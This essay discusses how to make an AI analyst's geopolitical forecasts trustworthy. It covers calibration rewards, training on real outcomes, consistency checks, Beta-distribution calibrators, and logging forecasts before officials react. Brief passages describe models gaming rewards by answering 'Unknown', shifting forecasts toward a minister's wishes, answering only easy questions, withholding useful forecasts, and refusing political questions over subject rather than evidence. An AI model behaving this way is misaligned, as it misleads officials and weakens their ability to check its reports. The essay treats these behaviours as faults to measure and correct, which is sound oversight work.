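A politicized analyst's errors depend on what the minister wants, so they don't all go in the same direction. Suppose the analyst gives a 50% chance to events the minister wants, which happen 35% of the time, and to an equal number of events the minister doesn't want, which happen 65% of the time. Over the whole set, half of the events happen, so the analyst looks perfectly calibrated. A researcher could find the bias by checking the two groups separately, but somebody would have to record what the minister wanted, and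 the minister may be able to prevent that.

The three cases partly support this reply. Kent admitted within two years that the Cuba estimate had been wrong, and the Israeli inquiry named the main errors within six months of the war, but whether pressure distorted the Iraq estimate is still disputed. FPRI adds that politicization leaves lasting distrust, and that policymakers then rely more on their own instincts and less on intelligence of any kind.

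Overconfidence can also be hard to admit. Kent conceded the mistake but defended the method that had produced it, and wrote that similar evidence would probably lead to the same kind of misjudgment again. Correcting overconfidence also requires a long record. It would take about 20 independent crises to show with reasonable confidence that attacks an analyst gave a 3% chance really had a 20% chance, and the government should expect about four surprise attacks over that period.

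A language model has an important advantage over a human analyst because researchers can ask it about hundreds of crises in which the government has no stake. The government can then learn about the model's faults without suffering disasters of its own. The advantage is smaller if the model's calibration differs between topics, or if the developer replaces the model before enough of those crises have ended to measure its calibration.

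Politicization is the greater danger when leaders badly want a particular answer and control the people who would check it, as may have happened over Iraq. Like miscalibration, it produces false certainty, but it also prevents anyone from correcting it. Miscalibration is the greater danger when nobody has a strong preference, as with most of the warnings a government receives, and when officials trust an analyst for its reputation instead of its results. If an independent model has a long record on similar questions, officials may have reason to take its 3% forecast seriously, after any recalibration. But when a new version of the model makes its first forecasts about an unfamiliar crisis, independence alone is no good reason to prefer its 3% to a base rate of 20%.

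## What makes an AI analyst's confidence more trustworthy?

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities, correct its forecasts afterwards, or check them against each other. Agencies that use the model can keep records that expose its errors. Most of these measures require outcomes, which in geopolitics are often rare, slow to arrive or secret.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that earns rewards only for correct answers gains nothing by stating its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by subtracting a Brier-type penalty. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and receives

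Reward = correctness − (c − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence c equals p, the model's true chance of being right, so the model does best by stating p. That leaves p², which is largest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

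Without the separate reward for correctness, the model could score better by giving bad answers. Under the penalty alone, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would score −0.16 on average if the model stated 20% confidence, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The Brier score alone is enough for yes-or-no forecasts, because the model can't choose which event to forecast.

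Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Its ECE was 0.37 when they rewarded only correctness and 0.03 when they used the combined reward, with almost the same accuracy (63% and 62%). The better calibration carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the ECEs were 0.46 and 0.21. Telling the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, which suggests that the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

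### Training on real outcomes

Those questions all had known answers. To train a forecaster in a similar way, developers need many events whose outcomes they know but the model's training data doesn't include. They usually take a model whose training data ended some time ago and generate questions from later news.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) at Lightning Rod Labs trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. The model made four forecasts for each question, which were graded with a logarithmic score, and training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring ones more likely. The model's expected calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on 293 Metaculus questions. On 500 of the company's own questions, it fell from 0.17 to 0.06, where chance alone would produce about 0.05. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model didn't improve its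 calibration.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, OpenForecaster, mostly on questions with no fixed list of answers, such as who will become a country's next prime minister. When they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This happened because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". When they added another point for correctness, the guess's average reward rose to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

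They also found that more than 40% of their selected questions contained the answer, although they had given instructions against this. Training on such questions made the model worse at forecasting.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* provides an independent test of both models. It used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, and 3,208 from Kalshi that resolved after August 2025.

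| Model | ECE on Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B after Lightning Rod's training | 0.046 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B after OpenForecaster's training | 0.084 | 0.093 |

Lightning Rod's training improved calibration on the first set of questions but worsened it on Kalshi questions. One possible reason is that 83% of the events in the first set did not happen. A model that had learned to give low probabilities would look well calibrated on that set but badly calibrated on sets where more events happened. Always answering 17% would have given a Brier score of 0.141 on the first set, close to the 0.137 of Lightning Rod's model and better than OpenForecaster's 0.157. Good calibration on these questions therefore required little knowledge of the individual events.

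The forecasting company Mantic trained a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with a reward based on the Brier score. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score on a past Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical probability the model gave to the correct outcome therefore rose from about 65% to 69%. Mantic published no calibration figures, so the improvement could have come entirely from better discrimination. Some training questions also came from after the tournament and could have hinted at its outcomes, though a single reward per forecast teaches a model few specific facts.

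Outcome training can correct habits that show up across thousands of questions, such as giving 90% probabilities too readily. It is less suited to wars and coups, because there are few examples to train on. Lightning Rod's questions covered only the next few days or weeks. An agency could train a model on its own secret outcomes, but it might not have enough of them. The Canadian intelligence division described earlier produced 1,514 usable forecasts in almost seven years, less than a third of Lightning Rod's training set. *FutureWorld* (2026) offers a way to train on live questions, but this requires waiting for each outcome.

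### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors in a model's forecasts are visible before the outcome is known. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. A government also can't be more likely to fall by March than by June, because a fall by March is also a fall by June. If a model gives a ceasefire 70% and no ceasefire 52%, its two errors must total at least 22 percentage points, whatever the true probability is.

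Knowing which number to change is harder. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a government will fall by March and a 40% chance that it will fall by June. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 30% and 40%, the March forecast improves, but the June forecast, which was right, becomes five points too high. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Because the true probabilities are consistent, this kind of adjustment can never increase that total, but an official who asked only about June gets a worse answer.

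In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan and colleagues had a model write related questions for each forecasting question, covering, for example, the opposite event, a full set of alternatives, or a series of events that each imply the next. GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each question separately. A smaller model then read all the forecasts together and used the reasoning behind them to revise the probabilities. Its training penalised inaccuracy, inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts.

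The next table compares this method with simpler versions and alternatives. The last two columns show how much each one reduced inconsistency.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Sums that should equal 100% | Events in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
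| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest consistent adjustment | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The inconsistency penalty made the forecasts more consistent, but accuracy improved about as much without it. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on reading the reasoning behind the forecasts. When GPT-5.1 had to reconcile the numbers without that reasoning, it removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate.

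Better calibration can also come with less consistency. OpenForecaster's training improved its calibration, but Chandak and colleagues found that contradictions between its forecasts for events and for their opposites grew by 37% or 46%, depending on the measure.

Forecasts can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. A model might give war a 2% chance by March, 3% by June and 5% by December, and give a 95% chance of peace through December. These forecasts are consistent, but if war follows 20% of such crises by December, the model is overconfident. Consistency checks can be run without knowing outcomes, so an agency can use them on secret or distant events as soon as the model answers.

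### Adding a range to the probability

A single probability doesn't show how firmly the evidence supports it. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, published in May 2026, introduced the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which replaces a model's probability with a distribution over possible probabilities. In its simplest form, this is a Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β:

mean = α ÷ (α + β)

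variance = mean × (1 − mean) ÷ (α + β + 1)

The mean is the corrected forecast, and the variance measures its uncertainty. With α = 3 and β = 2, the mean is 60% and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 20 points. With α = 30 and β = 20, the mean is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only 7 points. An official could treat the second forecast as less likely to change when new evidence arrives, like the forecast of the analyst who knew of 200 border clashes instead of 10.

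The right width for the calibrator's range can't be learned from outcomes alone, because each event either happens or doesn't, and the probability of either result depends only on the mean. The calibrator was therefore also trained on human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices over time on Polymarket. It is a language model with one billion parameters. Its only inputs are the question and another model's forecast, so it works with commercial models whose internal workings are hidden.

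For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator lowered the ECE from 0.104 to 0.027 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Platt scaling lowered the ECE almost as much, to 0.034. But on Kalshi, another market, Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. This is good evidence that the calibrator can work on questions from a different source, but only 23 of the Kalshi questions were about world affairs.

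Forecasts with a higher variance tended to have larger errors, while the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors. However, when α + β is fixed, the variance of a beta distribution is largest at a mean of 50%, where even a calibrated forecaster has the highest expected Brier score. The variance could therefore predict errors without providing any information beyond the mean. A better test would compare forecasts with the same mean but different variances.

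The calibrator was trained to set its ranges from how much human forecasters disagreed, which doesn't always reflect how weak the evidence is. If a government deceives everyone in the same way before an attack, forecasters will agree and the range may be narrow. Once trained, the calibrator doesn't need a crowd of forecasters, so an agency can use it on secret questions, but nobody can tell how well it works on them until some have resolved.

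### Scoring every forecast by topic

An agency that scores its model's forecasts separately for each topic can find miscalibration that a pooled figure hides. A pooled record can still show a general tendency, such as the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. The agency needs to score every forecast, because staff who choose afterwards which ones to count may leave out the embarrassing ones.

Staff with clearance can determine what happened, so secrecy need not be a major obstacle here. It could even help, because the outcome of a secret event is unlikely to be in a new model's training data. An agency that can run models on its own secure computers could therefore test each new version on old secret questions with less risk that the model has already seen the answers.

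Calibration on rare events remains hard to check because few topics will supply enough forecasts to detect a moderate error. For slow events, the agency can score questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether troops will move this month. Good calibration on these questions is encouraging but doesn't establish that the model's five-year forecasts are calibrated too.

### Recording forecasts before officials respond

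If an agency records a model's forecast before the principal sees it, and again after any objection, it can measure how much the objections changed the forecast. Once the outcomes are known, it can score both versions. If the later forecasts are more accurate, the objections probably contained useful information. If they are less accurate, the model may have shifted toward the principal's view without good reason.

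An agency can detect a large enough bias before outcomes are known. Suppose a model's average probability for events that a minister hopes for rises from 40% to 50% after it receives the minister's reactions. Individual forecasts may rightly rise or fall, but a consistent rise across many unrelated questions suggests sycophancy, unless there was unexpectedly good news. The agency can also rerun the model with the same evidence but without the minister's opinion, much as Atwell and colleagues did. The support for this measure comes from such experiments, not from trials in government.

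The record of an AI analyst's forecasts needs to include every run, because GPT-5.1's answers vary enough that an official could ask the same question repeatedly and pass on only the most convenient number. Someone outside the principal's control also has to keep the record, or the principal could delete unwelcome forecasts.

### Using independent models and human dissent

Adding a second model helps when its errors differ from the first one's, but models from different companies can still make similar errors. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar predictions, and combining them helped little. Combining either one with Grok 4 or Mantic's own trained model helped more. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one from each of the others. Mantic appears to have chosen and scored this combination on the same questions, so the benefit may be smaller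 on new ones.

Human analysts can notice something all the models have missed, and their dissent can be useful even if officials mostly distrust it. Take the earlier example, in which a precaution costs 10, an attack costs 100 and a check costs 4. Suppose the model gives an attack a 3% chance and a dissenting analyst gives it 30%. An official who gives the analyst's estimate a quarter of the weight should put the chance at about 10%. Doing nothing then costs about 10 on average, while checking costs about 5, including the precaution if it proves necessary. At the model's 3%, checking would not have been worthwhile.

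Disagreement is visible before the outcome is known, so it can guide the search for evidence on questions about rare, slow or secret events. But the historical evidence for the value of dissent is easy to overstate, because people remember John McCone's correct warning about Cuba and forget dissenters who were wrong. An agency can reduce this bias by recording each dissent as a probability and scoring it like any other forecast, but it also has to protect the people who dissent.

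### Declining to give a number

A model can also decline to give a probability when it has little basis for one, which prevents an official from mistaking a guess for a researched forecast. The experiment with OpenForecaster shows that training can change how often a model declines, but a model that declines often doesn't necessarily decline the right questions. Current models may refuse political questions more because of the subject than because they lack evidence.

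When a model declines to forecast, the official still has to decide what to do, so a base rate with a wide range will often be more useful than no answer. The agency can score any refusal as if the model had stated the base rate, which keeps the model from improving its record by answering only easy questions.

When the model declines to give the official a forecast, the agency could also have it record a probability that the official doesn't see. Once enough events have resolved, the agency could check whether these withheld forecasts were more accurate than the base rate. If they were, the model was withholding useful information. For rare events this check may take decades, and until then the agency has to judge each refusal by the evidence the model had.
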